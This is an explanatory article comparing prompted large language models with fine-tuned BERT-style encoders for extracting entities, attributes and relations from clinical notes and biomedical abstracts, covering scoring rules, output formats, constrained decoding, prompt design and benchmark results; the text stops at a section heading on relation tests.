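# How reliable are prompted language models at extracting information from clinical and biomedical text, and what do they cost?

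## The task, the text and how extractions are scored

Clinical information extraction turns free text, such as a doctor's note or a journal abstract, into structured records that a computer can search and count. These records list the diseases, drugs and test results in the text, the facts that qualify each one, and the links between them. Two kinds of system do this work. A fine-tuned encoder is a small model of the BERT family, typically with 100 to 400 million parameters, that developers train on hand-labelled text to tag each word as part of a disease, a drug or neither. A prompted model is a general-purpose large language model, such as GPT or Claude, that writes out its answer from plain-language instructions, given alone (zero-shot) or with a few worked examples (few-shot), with no change to its weights. *Domain-specific versus general large language models* (Elvas and Carvalho, 2026)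 reviewed 47 studies from 2022 to 2025, of which 83% used BERT-based models and 55% used GPT-based ones, so at least 38% used both.

### What only the text holds

Hospitals store diagnosis codes, laboratory values and prescriptions as structured data. Clinicians write much of the rest as prose, partly because prose is quicker and partly because forms have no place to record reasoning. *Multimodal data for predictive medicine* (2026), a review of data in intensive care, gives the example of a note in which a clinician attributes a patient's low blood pressure to probable septic shock. A table of vital signs would record the low pressure but not its suspected cause.

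MIMIC is a public database of de-identified hospital records used in thousands of research papers. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 of its discharge summaries, the documents doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, into tables and compared them with the tables MIMIC already had. Four kinds of information were missing from the existing tables: the drugs the patient went home on, the physical examination, the patient's condition at discharge, and results such as the interpretation of scans. Past medical history was already coded, but the summaries yielded ten times as many entries.

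General practice looks similar. In *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary-based tool to extract medical concepts from the notes of 1.8 million Dutch patients, then looked for a similar code in the same patient's record. Only 13% of the concepts had one, while 42% of the coded concepts also appeared in the text. The 13% covers every sort of concept, including many that no doctor would think of coding; for diagnoses and other conditions, the share was 36%. The balance also varied by illness, with almost twelve concepts in the text for each structured entry in visits about depression, but little more than one in visits about diabetes. The popular claim that 80% of health-record data is unstructured comes from business data, according to the same study, and the true proportion varies between sets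 of records.

The codes are also not a random sample of what doctors know. *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer*, published in June 2026, cites earlier work on pancreatic and bladder cancer in which 38% of possible symptoms appeared only in the free text of primary care records. Doctors tended to code alarming symptoms and leave vague ones in the free text, so a researcher who searched only the codes would miss many early warning signs.

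The gap affects care as well as research, because software that warns of drug allergies or interactions needs structured entries. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* reports that an audit at University College London Hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic found only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses were recorded on the problem list, the structured summary of a patient's conditions.

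PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, grows by about 5,000 articles a day, according to *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The people who build databases of genes, drugs and diseases cannot read journal papers that quickly, which is the motive for automating extraction.

### Why notes are harder than abstracts

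Clinical notes are often written hurriedly in shorthand for colleagues, whereas abstracts are edited for a wider audience. In a note, "RA" may mean rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air, and "MS" may mean morphine sulfate or multiple sclerosis. Kugic, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* that clinicians rarely spell out an abbreviation at its first use, as is customary in papers, and that some of their short forms exist in only one institution. Terminology in papers can also be inconsistent or ambiguous. Chen and colleagues cite 763 different terms for long COVID, and "AP2" can be a gene, a chemical or a cell line.

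Clinical notes also contain a lot of duplicated text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analyzed 104 million notes written between 2015 and 2020 in one American health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it fell inside a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The method misses paraphrase, so the real figure is probably higher, although shared templates account for some of the apparent copying between authors. For extraction, outdated information is a bigger problem than the extra text. "Started metformin" can be copied from note to note long after the patient has stopped taking it, and an error pasted into ten notes looks like ten separate observations.

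Negation is the usual third complaint, and the evidence for it is more mixed. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) marked negation and uncertainty in more than 20,000 sentences. Negation was about as common in abstracts (13.45% of sentences) as in radiology reports (13.55%), but the cues were easier to recognise in the reports. The word "or" signalled uncertainty in 98% of its uses in the reports and only 9% in the abstracts. Radiology reports are probably tidier than ward notes, so the result may not hold for all clinical text.

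Clinical text is distinctive in how much its meaning depends on qualifiers. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells extraction software, tabulated i2b2, a public test set from 2010, in *Beyond Negation Detection*. Of its 12,592 medical problems, 2,594 were absent and 131 belonged to someone other than the patient. Including those that were possible, hypothetical or conditional, almost a third were something other than a plain fact about the patient. A single sentence can also contain several qualifiers. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, gives an example in which the patient denies chest pain, a sister had a heart attack at 45, and a statin is planned, depending on future blood tests.

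### Entities, attributes and relations in one note

An invented note is enough to define the terms:

> No chest pain. Mother had breast cancer. Started metformin 500 mg twice daily for type 2 diabetes.

An entity is a mention in the text of a thing of a chosen type. If the types are symptom, disease, drug, strength and frequency, the note has six entities: chest pain, breast cancer, metformin, 500 mg, twice daily and type 2 diabetes. An attribute is a fact that changes what an entity means. In the note, the chest pain is negated, and the breast cancer is the mother's. A relation is a typed link between two entities. The note has three relations, which link metformin to its strength, its frequency and the disease it is taken for.

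Research teams choose different types of entity to extract. The n2c2 corpus of 505 clinical notes, which *Extraction of Information Related to Drug Safety Surveillance* describes, covers drugs and information related to them. Under its rules, an annotator would mark four entities in the invented note, but not the chest pain or the mother's cancer. *CardioLM* (2026), a suite of encoders for cardiology text, has types for diseases, symptoms, procedures and medications, but none for doses or frequencies.

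The gold standard is the set of human labels against which researchers score a system. For BioScope, two linguists labeled the text separately, and the person who wrote the guidelines settled their disagreements. In the clinical part, the linguists agreed fairly well on which word did the negating (91 out of 100) but much less well on exactly which stretch of text it negated (76). No system can be expected to agree with such labels much better than careful people agree with each other. Gold standards also contain mistakes. Stinard's reference answers began as automatic labels with 54 corrections by a physician, and eight of them wrongly assigned the patient a disease from the family history section.

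### Scoring a sample output

Suppose a model is given the invented note and returns six items: chest pain, breast cancer, metformin, 500 mg, diabetes and hypertension. Hypertension is an unsupported value, an output that the source text does not contain or imply. Exact match requires the extracted text to have the same boundaries as the reference annotation, while relaxed match accepts overlapping text.

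| Gold standard | Type | Model output | Exact match | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest pain | symptom | chest pain | correct | correct |
| breast cancer | disease | breast cancer | correct | correct |
| metformin | drug | metformin | correct | correct |
| 500 mg | strength | 500 mg | correct | correct |
| twice daily | frequency | (nothing) | missed | missed |
| type 2 diabetes | disease | diabetes | wrong and missed | correct |
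| (nothing) | | hypertension | wrong | wrong |

Call the correct outputs true positives (TP), the wrong outputs false positives (FP) and the missed entities false negatives (FN). Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of outputs that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true items found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

Under exact match there are four true positives, two false positives and two false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are all 4/6, or 0.67. Under relaxed match "diabetes" counts as found, which raises all three to 5/6, or 0.83. The three measures are equal here only because the model returned as many items as the gold standard has. A model that returned only metformin would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.17. Its F1 would be 0.29, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the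 two numbers.

Both matching rules can misjudge a partly correct answer. When the correct answer is "type 2 diabetes" and the model extracts only "diabetes", exact match counts two errors, a wrong output and a missed entity, although most readers would call the answer nearly right. Relaxed match counts the same answer as correct, although the missing "type 2" matters a great deal to anyone choosing a treatment.

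Now suppose that the model drops the word "no" and the word "mother". All six outputs stay the same, so the entity score is still 0.67 or 0.83, but in the structured record the patient now has chest pain and breast cancer. If an item also needed the correct attributes to count as correct, the score would fall to 0.33 under exact match and 0.50 under relaxed match. Some corpora include attributes in their entity categories. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) uses Japanese case reports with 113 entity categories, some of which separate affirmed findings from negated ones and the patient from other people, so a lost negation there counts as a type error.

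If the model misses "twice daily", it cannot link metformin to its frequency, and anyone working out the daily dose from the record would get 500 mg instead of the prescribed 1,000 mg. The omission lowers the entity score by the same amount as missing a mention of a symptom that the patient does not have.

### Why two F1 scores may not be comparable

The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) scored one group of extraction tasks on scientific papers under three rules. Average F1 was 20.7 out of 100 under strict matching, 42.7 under medium and 71.3 under lenient. Much of the difference came from answers that had the right content but different wording or boundaries.

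An encoder labels the words of the note itself, so each entity comes with its position, whereas a prompted model writes a list and may paraphrase the note. To compare the two on equal terms, Han and colleagues discarded the positions and scored the unique pairs of label and text within each sentence, which reduced 15,119 labelled mentions to 12,919 scored pairs. Their relaxed rule accepted a pair if the extracted text contained the reference text or the reverse. This rule would accept "diabetes" on the invented note, but also "pain" for "chest pain".

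F1 also depends on how it is averaged across entity types. Micro-averaged F1 pools the counts for all types, while macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the scores for each type, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. On the metformin note, relaxed match gives a micro F1 of 0.83 but a macro F1 of 0.76, because the one missed item was the only frequency. A 2023 review, *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing*, found that studies often did not report which average or matching rule they used. It also cites a technical note on two formulas that are both called macro F1 and can differ by as much as 0.5.

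All of this is span-level scoring, which judges each marked stretch of text. Field-level scoring judges one answer per patient or document, like an entry in a form filled in from a chart. The prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) allows three answers to its clinical questions: yes, no and not documented. For alcohol use, the answer is "no" if the patient "denies alcohol use" and "not documented" if the text doesn't mention it.

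On a form with five such fields, the correct answers for the metformin note are no for chest pain, not documented for breast cancer in the patient, not documented for hypertension, yes for diabetes, and metformin for the diabetes drug. The model that lost "no" and "mother" answers yes to the first four, so it gets two of the five fields right, or 0.40. The same reading scored 0.67 or 0.83 on spans. If the form had twenty more diseases, none of them in the note, and the model correctly marked them all as not documented, its accuracy would rise to 22 out of 25, or 0.88, even though it would still wrongly record chest pain, breast cancer and hypertension for the patient. Field-level accuracy therefore means little unless the number of fields with nothing documented is also reported.

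Scores can also differ because some tests ask models to do more of the work than others. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026), a benchmark of what clinicians intend with a patient's treatment, gave models 600 passages already marked by hand and asked them only to label each one. In a second test, the models had to find the intentions in whole notes, and accuracy was measured only on the ones they found. The gold standard for that test was a sample of 1,939 intentions, while a Claude Sonnet model returned 6,331. Many of the extra ones were probably right, so the precision figure is a lower bound.

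To avoid relying on an incomplete gold standard, Schwethelm and colleagues had three doctors check extractions against the original summaries. The doctors judged 13,744 items, one at a time, in tables that two Gemini models had helped to produce. This method also avoids disputes about the boundaries of extracted text, but a reviewer who starts from the model's list is probably slower to notice omissions.

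## How a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted model each extract

Most of the practical differences between the two kinds of system arise because an encoder labels text and a prompted model generates text. A sentence from the invented note shows how: "Started metformin 500 mg twice daily for type 2 diabetes."

### An encoder labels the text

The encoder first splits the sentence into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, so "metformin" might become "met", "form" and "in". It then computes a list of numbers for each token that reflects the words on both sides, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score for every possible tag. Under the usual scheme, B marks the token that begins an entity, I a token inside one, and O a token outside all of them. Five entity types need eleven tags, a B and an I for each type plus O. The correct tags for the sentence are:

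> Started (O) met (B-drug) form (I-drug) in (I-drug) 500 (B-strength) mg (I-strength) twice (B-frequency) daily (I-frequency) for (O) type (B-disease) 2 (I-disease) diabetes (I-disease)

Picking the best tag for each token separately can produce impossible sequences. Suppose the last three tokens have these invented scores:

| Token | B-disease | I-disease | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| type | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
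| 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| diabetes | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The best tags are O, I, I, with a total of 4.8, but an entity cannot start in its middle. Many encoders therefore end in a conditional random field (CRF), a decoder that scores whole sequences of tags:

score = Σᵢ [ e(i, yᵢ) + t(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ) ]

Here e is the score of tag y for token i, as in the table, and t is a score, learned in training, for moving from one tag to the next. If t is very low for the move from O to I and zero for the others, the highest-scoring sequence is B, I, I, with a score of 4.5. A short program then joins each B to the I tags that follow it. Because each token's position in the note is known, the result is a set of exact spans.

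An encoder of this kind can mislabel text, but it cannot return "hypertension" for a note that never mentions it. It also cannot return an allergy if nobody labelled allergies in its training data. Each token gets only one tag, which causes trouble when entities overlap or come in pieces. In "pain in both hips and legs", the pain in the legs is a separate finding whose words are not next to each other. Such broken-up mentions make up 6.5 to 8.5% of the entities in CADEC, a corpus of patients' forum posts about two drugs (Epron, Coulet and Alam, 2026, *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*). Developers can add layers of tags or special tags for these cases, but this makes the model more complicated.

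### A prompted model writes an answer

A prompt for the same job usually contains a description of the task, a definition of each entity type, rules from the human annotators' guidelines, a few worked examples, the required output format and the note. The examples can be the same for every note, or a program can choose them for each note. Ye and Mitchell (2026), in *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*, put the one to ten labelled training texts most similar to each new text in the prompt. A similar example is more likely to show how the annotators labelled the phrases in the new text.

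The model then generates its answer one token at a time. For the metformin sentence the answer might be a list in JSON, a standard format for structured data:

```
{"text": "metformin", "type": "drug"}
{"text": "500 mg", "type": "strength"}
{"text": "twice daily", "type": "frequency"}
{"text": "type 2 diabetes", "type": "disease"}
```

Adding allergies to this system takes one more line in the prompt. But nothing ties the answer to the words of the note, so the model can write "hypertension" as easily as "metformin". The list also doesn't give positions in the note, so anyone who wants to highlight the evidence for a reviewer or score the model on exact spans has to match the answer back to the source.

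### Why quoting works better than counting

A language model asked for a phrase's position can get it wrong, because the model receives tokens and has no direct access to how many characters each one contains. Counting from zero, "type 2 diabetes" starts at character 41 of the sentence and ends just before character 56. If the model answers 40 to 55, the program cuts out " type 2 diabete".

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to produce each of five output formats. One of their test sets was GENIA, a corpus of molecular biology abstracts. The table shows the metformin sentence in their formats, with the eight models' average F1 on GENIA.

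| Format | What the model writes for the disease | F1 on GENIA (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Inline brackets | the whole sentence, with [type 2 diabetes DISEASE] in place | 79.0 |
| Inline XML tags | the whole sentence, with a tag before and after the disease | 78.9 |
| JSON grouped by type | disease: "type 2 diabetes" | 78.2 |
| JSON with occurrence number | "type 2 diabetes", disease, first occurrence | 77.9 |
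| JSON with character positions | "type 2 diabetes", disease, 41, 56 | 34.8 |

The first four formats are within about one point of each other. The last one also contains the quoted text, so its much lower score probably comes almost entirely from the character positions. Epron and colleagues found the same with smaller models, of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Three formats that relied on character positions scored below 0.15, while the best format, which quoted the mentions, reached 0.80. In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned model did better with simple symbols around each entity than with JSON positions.

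All of those models were trained on the format. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested prompted models without such training, on general text in thirteen languages. Llama 3.3 70B scored 82.8 when it tagged a copy of the input, 81.7 when it quoted each entity in JSON and 27.7 when it gave character positions. Putting a number before each word of the input raised the last score to 70.0. Some models could also work out positions by numbering the input's characters in a long reasoning passage before answering, but this used many more tokens and sometimes reached the output limit.

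Tagging a copy of the text was the most consistent method across the four tasks that Semin and colleagues tried. It also produces the longest output, because the model must rewrite the whole note even if it contains only two entities. A list of quotations grows only with the number and length of the entities, so it is attractive for long hospital documents.

Both methods depend on exact copying, but models tend to correct typos, capitals and spacing as they copy. In an example from Semin and colleagues, the input names a French town as "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. The model returned "Saint-Gaudens", which a simple search of the input cannot find. Clinical notes are full of typos and odd spacing, so the problem is likely to be common there. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) asked models to quote the passages of patient notes that justified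 a diagnosis code. Repeating three times the instruction to keep the original wording helped somewhat, but some quotations still differed from the notes.

The usual remedy is to search repeatedly, with looser matching each time. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026), built for text on crop breeding, looks first for the exact string, then ignores capitalization, then differences in spacing, then punctuation. These steps are fairly safe, but accepting any sufficiently similar string is riskier in medicine, because "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" differ by one character.

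Repeated mentions cause a different problem. If "metformin" appears four times in a note, once as a drug the patient has stopped, the quotation alone does not identify which mention the model meant. Developers can also ask for an occurrence number, such as "second", which still requires counting but of a much easier kind. Semin and colleagues report that this raised scores by roughly 30 to 50 points on an artificial task full of repeated phrases, but gave no clear benefit on ordinary text, where most entities were unique.

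Semin and colleagues also tried to prevent copying errors altogether. Their method, LogitMatch, restricts which tokens the model can choose while it writes a quotation. The first token must occur in the input, and each later token must either continue that passage or end the quotation. The model can still choose the wrong passage, but it can't alter or invent one. The method eliminated failed matches and helped on text with unusual spacing, although Llama 3.3 70B's score on named entities fell from 81.7 to 79.8. It requires control over the model's token choices, so it works on models that a hospital runs itself.

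### Invalid output and forced formats

A program can only use a model's answer if it can parse it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), small open models extracted data from doctors' notes. Several wrapped the JSON in formatting marks or added remarks that made it invalid, and one left out commas. Older models were much worse. In *Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes*, del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores (2025) found that a version of Llama 2 trained on computer code gave a usable answer for 99% of documents when asked for a simple list for each entity type, but for only 16% when asked for nested JSON.

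More instructions do not reliably prevent invalid outputs. When Ye and Mitchell told Llama 3.1 8B to preserve the text exactly, not to summarise and to annotate both title and abstract, the number of valid outputs fell from 33 to 23 out of 40. Giving the same model ten examples instead of one, on a set of abstracts about diseases, raised the share of invalid outputs from 4.0% to 29.3%. F1 rose from 0.489 to 0.551, but Ye and Mitchell calculated it only on the valid outputs. GPT-4o produced no invalid outputs on the same abstracts, and its F1 rose from 0.670 to 0.745, so the problem mostly affects weaker models.

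Constrained decoding guarantees a valid format. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the permitted fields and values, and at each step software blocks any token that would violate it. For example, after the model has written "metformin" and opened the field for its type, it can only write one of the five type names. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this feature, but each accepts only some kinds of schema, and accuracy sometimes fell on large or deeply nested ones.

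Enforcing JSON output lowers accuracy much more in some models than in others. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effects of requesting JSON and enforcing it separately, on one fixed task. Requesting it changed accuracy by a few points in either direction. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that a strict schema leaves a model no room to work through the problem before answering. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six small models reasoned freely about a letter puzzle, with constraints applied only to the final answer, and accuracy rose for all six, by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

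*The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that constraints can turn visible format errors into well-formed wrong answers. If the schema doesn't allow "unclear" in the type field, a model that would have written it has to pick a type, and the result contains no format error for the downstream program to flag. Ordinary schemas also restrict only the structure and the list of types, not the quoted text, so "hypertension" would pass.

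### What to put in the prompt

The best-known evidence that prompt content matters comes from *Improving Large Language Models for Clinical Named Entity Recognition via Prompt Engineering* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which built up a prompt for GPT-4 in stages. The study tested it on synthetic discharge summaries (MTSamples) and reports of side effects after vaccination (VAERS). The model returned a copy of the text with a tag around each entity.

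| Prompt | Relaxed F1, MTSamples | Relaxed F1, VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Task and output format | 0.804 | 0.583 |
| + definitions and rules from the annotation guidelines | 0.827 | 0.660 |
| + rules written after studying the model's errors | 0.838 | 0.686 |
| + one example | 0.849 | 0.690 |
| + five examples | 0.861 | 0.736 |
| Fine-tuned encoder (BioClinicalBERT), for comparison | 0.901 | 0.802 |

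A typical rule in the third row was not to mark consultations as tests, which GPT models often did on the training data. Hu and colleagues picked the examples at random. Every stage helped on both sets, but the individual gains are small. The error-based rules added 0.011 on MTSamples, or three or four of the test set's 284 entities. The overall improvement is more convincing, especially on VAERS, where the entity types are less familiar.

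In Baroian's *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (2025), however, GPT-4o's F1 on CADEC fell from 0.831 with a short prompt to 0.787 with a long one that had detailed guidelines and five complete examples. With the long prompt, GPT-4o found slightly more entities (recall of 0.854 against 0.826) but marked many more wrongly (precision of 0.729 against 0.835).

One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues took their definitions from the guidelines used to create the gold standard, whereas the definitions in Baroian's long prompt do not match the corpus, CADEC. In CADEC, a disease is the condition for which the patient took the drug. The long prompt defines it as any diagnosed condition, so a model that followed it would label too many conditions as diseases. The prompt also defines a finding as a medical observation or test result, while CADEC uses that type largely for problems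 the patient did not experience.

The short prompt also departs from the corpus. One of its examples labels a headache from Lipitor as a symptom, though in CADEC it would be an adverse reaction. But the short prompt has no definitions to mislead the model, and unlike the long prompt, it includes a rule to label a token O when uncertain. That rule alone could account for much of the higher precision.

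The output format probably made things worse. Baroian asked for one tag per token, so the model had to produce a list of exactly the right length. A single skipped tag can shift every later tag onto the wrong word. In one early test, the model added 913 extra O tags after the end of the text. Stating the required number of tags reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Baroian also suspects that the long prompt's examples confused the model. They are whole forum posts followed by long runs of O, whereas the short prompt's examples are phrases of four or five words.

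Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can only guess at the cause. The two results are compatible if information about how the annotators made their decisions helps and prompt length alone does not. Fine-tuning supplies that information more directly. After training on 100 examples, GPT-4o reached 0.871 with the same long prompt.

Baroian's comparison with encoders is less reliable than the comparison between the two prompts, which used the same model and scoring method. The three encoders scored between 0.605 and 0.645, while other researchers obtained roughly 0.66 to 0.68 with similar models on the same corpus. Baroian acknowledges that this gap raises doubts about the results.

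### A comparison with 113 categories

In a Japanese study from November 2026, Han and colleagues trained two encoders, each with a CRF decoder, on 1,672 sentences from published case reports of rare diseases. One encoder was pretrained on Japanese clinical records and the other on Japanese Wikipedia. They compared the encoders on 433 test sentences with nine open-weight models of 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, which they tested first with a zero-shot prompt and then after fine-tuning on the same training sentences.

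| System | Relaxed F1 | Exact F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretrained on clinical records | 0.836 | 0.764 |
| Encoder pretrained on Wikipedia | 0.841 | 0.803 |
| MedGemma 27B, zero-shot (best of nine) | 0.337 | 0.218 |
| MedGemma 27B, zero-shot with forced JSON | 0.323 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned, limit of 900 output tokens | 0.829 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned, limit of 4,096 output tokens | 0.914 | 0.880 |

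The zero-shot scores are very low, partly because the test is harsh. The prompt gave the names of 109 categories, such as "quality_progress-improve-patient", with no definitions or examples. It also banned the answer "nashi" ("none"), which was the correct text for 56 of the 12,919 reference pairs. The reference labels are dense, with an average of 30 entities per sentence. MedGemma returned 18 and found 27% of the reference pairs. An annotation scheme this detailed is hard to guess from category names, so the result is weak evidence about simpler tasks or prompts like those of Hu and colleagues. The test also did not include the strongest commercial models.

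Forcing the output into valid JSON changed relaxed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of the nine models, as there were few formatting errors to fix. MedGemma, Gemma and Llama 3.3 had already produced readable JSON for every sentence, so their errors were in what they extracted.

The other two models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the constraint hurt their performance. LLM-jp-4-32B's score fell from 0.150 to zero when the constraint applied to the whole response, but it was 0.172 when Han and colleagues let the model reason freely and constrained only the answer. In a preliminary run, a schema that permitted optional spaces led the same model to produce blank space until it hit the output limit on 334 of the 433 sentences.

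After fine-tuning, the main problem was the length of the answers. With a limit of 900 output tokens, the eight models with at least 13 billion parameters scored 0.817 to 0.830, just below the encoders. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens (2,600 for two models with less room) added 0.052 to 0.085 to the scores of all nine models, with no change to their weights. The eight larger models then scored 0.882 to 0.914, above both encoders. The 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 0.833, about level with the encoders.

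The shorter limit cut off the answers for about a fifth of the sentences, but these held about half of all the entities, since a sentence with more to extract needs a longer list. Med42 70B's recall was 0.584 on the sentences it failed to finish and 0.935 on the rest. The clinical encoder's recall on the same two groups was 0.798 and 0.848. The unfinished sentences are therefore somewhat harder for any system, but truncation caused most of the large model's shortfall. An encoder has no such limit on its answer because it doesn't generate text, but its input is limited, so Han and colleagues split sentences of more than 510 tokens at punctuation marks and joined the results.

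Truncation is easy to miss if a team checks only whether its JSON is valid after repair. When a list was cut off in the middle, Han and colleagues kept the complete items and closed the brackets, a sensible repair that leaves a valid but shorter list. At the 900-token limit, 2,233 of the fine-tuned models' 11,691 outputs needed this repair, and only nine were unreadable.

The larger models' lead over the encoders also varied by category. On drugs, Med42 70B scored 0.95 and the clinical encoder scored 0.81. On mentions of a quantity rising in the patient, Med42 70B scored 0.67, below the encoder's 0.81. Medical pretraining made no consistent difference in three comparisons between a medical model and a general one.

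A generous output limit may still be too small for a model that reasons at length. Han and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B as an additional zero-shot test with a limit of 3,072 output tokens. It scored 0.300 with reasoning off. With reasoning on and a schema for the answer, it reached the limit before answering on 310 of the 433 sentences and scored 0.022.

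## Accuracy on annotated research corpora

Researchers usually compare prompted models with encoders on public, hand-labelled corpora. Later studies build on the April 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues. They prompted GPT-4 with zero, one or five examples and compared its scores with the best published results of encoders fine-tuned on the same corpora.

Two of their corpora test entity extraction. BC5CDR has chemicals, including drugs, marked in PubMed abstracts, and NCBI Disease has disease names marked in abstracts. Two others test relation extraction. ChemProt covers interactions between chemicals and proteins, such as inhibition and activation, and DDI2013 covers interactions between drugs. In the relation tests, the entities are already marked, and the system has to label the relation between each pair or answer that there is none.

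Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, repeated these tests on GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the same test texts and prompt templates. The table gives the best score from each study. Entity scores are exact-match F1 and relation scores are macro F1.

| Corpus | Best published encoder | GPT-4 | Best newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (chemicals) | 0.950 | 0.833 | 0.886 (GPT-5) |
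| NCBI Disease | 0.909 | 0.639 | 0.691 (GPT-5) |
| ChemProt | 0.734 | 0.376 | 0.616 (GPT-5) |
| DDI2013 | 0.792 | 0.331 | 0.787 (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4 was far behind on everything except chemicals. GPT-5 narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.12 on ChemProt, but only from 0.27 to 0.22 on diseases.

The encoder scores come from other teams' papers, and Chen and colleagues warn that some of those teams did much more than ordinary fine-tuning. The record score on NCBI Disease, for example, also relied on a large set of automatically labelled examples. But this extra work explains little of the gap, because a publicly available BioBERT model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.892 on the same corpus.

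Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably improve scores. On chemicals, GPT-4 scored 0.833 with one example and 0.798 with five, and GPT-5 scored 0.886 with none and 0.874 with five.

### Why chemicals are easier than diseases

The annotators of BC5CDR marked both chemicals and diseases in the same 1,500 abstracts, so scores on the two can be compared directly. Chen, Su and Sun (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, list exact F1 scores for GPT-4 of 0.837 on chemicals and 0.678 on diseases. The encoder BioMedBERT scored 0.933 and 0.856. Both models did worse on diseases, but GPT-4's F1 dropped about twice as much.

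People also find diseases harder than chemicals. According to *A knowledge-poor approach to chemical-disease relation extraction*, the two annotators of the BC5CDR test set agreed on 96% of chemicals and 89% of diseases. Both figures may be a little high, since the annotators used automatic tools that could have steered them to the same answers.

Chemical names are easier to extract than disease names, probably because most are short and have clear boundaries, as "metformin" does. A disease name is often a phrase, and annotators need a rule for how much of it to mark. In an example from Ye and Mitchell, the correct entity is "fibrosis", so a system that marks "interstitial fibrosis" is scored as wrong, though many doctors would prefer the longer answer. Annotators also need rules for general words such as "tumour" and for symptoms that may not count as diseases.

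The BC2GM corpus labels gene products as well as genes, so a model told only to find genes might miss the products. GPT-4 scored 0.572 on this corpus, and BioMedBERT scored 0.845.

### Ten similar examples

Ye and Mitchell, mentioned in the previous section for their method of choosing examples similar to each new text, compared five prompted models with four fine-tuned encoders on five corpora. The table shows the best encoder on each corpus and the two strongest prompted models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters. It gives each prompted model's scores with one example and with ten.

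| Corpus | Text and entity types | Best encoder | GPT-4o | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 792 abstracts; diseases | 0.891 | 0.670, 0.745 | 0.648, 0.724 |
| BC5CDR | 1,500 abstracts; chemicals and diseases | 0.940 | 0.737, 0.764 | 0.725, 0.770 |
| MedMentions | 4,392 abstracts; 21 types of concept | 0.639 | 0.363, 0.457 | 0.399, 0.509 |
| MTSamples | 163 synthetic discharge summaries; problems, treatments and tests | 0.800 | 0.561, 0.614 | 0.570, 0.680 |
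| VAERS | 91 reports of side effects after vaccination | 0.697 | 0.527, 0.599 | 0.463, 0.546 |

The best encoder outscored the better prompted model on every corpus, by 0.10 to 0.17. The largest gap, on BC5CDR, is probably overstated. Chen, Su and Sun report 0.933 for chemicals and 0.856 for diseases with a similar encoder, so a combined score should be around 0.90. Ye and Mitchell's 0.940 may be higher because they scored the encoders more leniently.

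In Ye and Mitchell's tests, more examples helped both models on all five corpora. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing examples similar to the input text, but found no benefit for entities or relations. The results may differ partly because Chen and colleagues used single sentences as examples in their entity tests, whereas Ye and Mitchell used whole abstracts, which show many more of the annotators' decisions. The choice of examples can matter more than the model. On NCBI Disease, GPT-4o with ten similar abstracts scored 0.745, while GPT-5 with five fixed examples scored 0.691.

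Accuracy also depended on the choice of encoder. Three of the four encoders were pretrained on biomedical text. The fourth, ModernBERT, is newer but general-purpose, and it was the weakest of the four on every corpus. On VAERS it scored 0.523, below GPT-4o and three of the open prompted models. If ModernBERT had been the only encoder tested, prompting would have appeared to beat fine-tuning on those reports.

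### Why relation tests disagree

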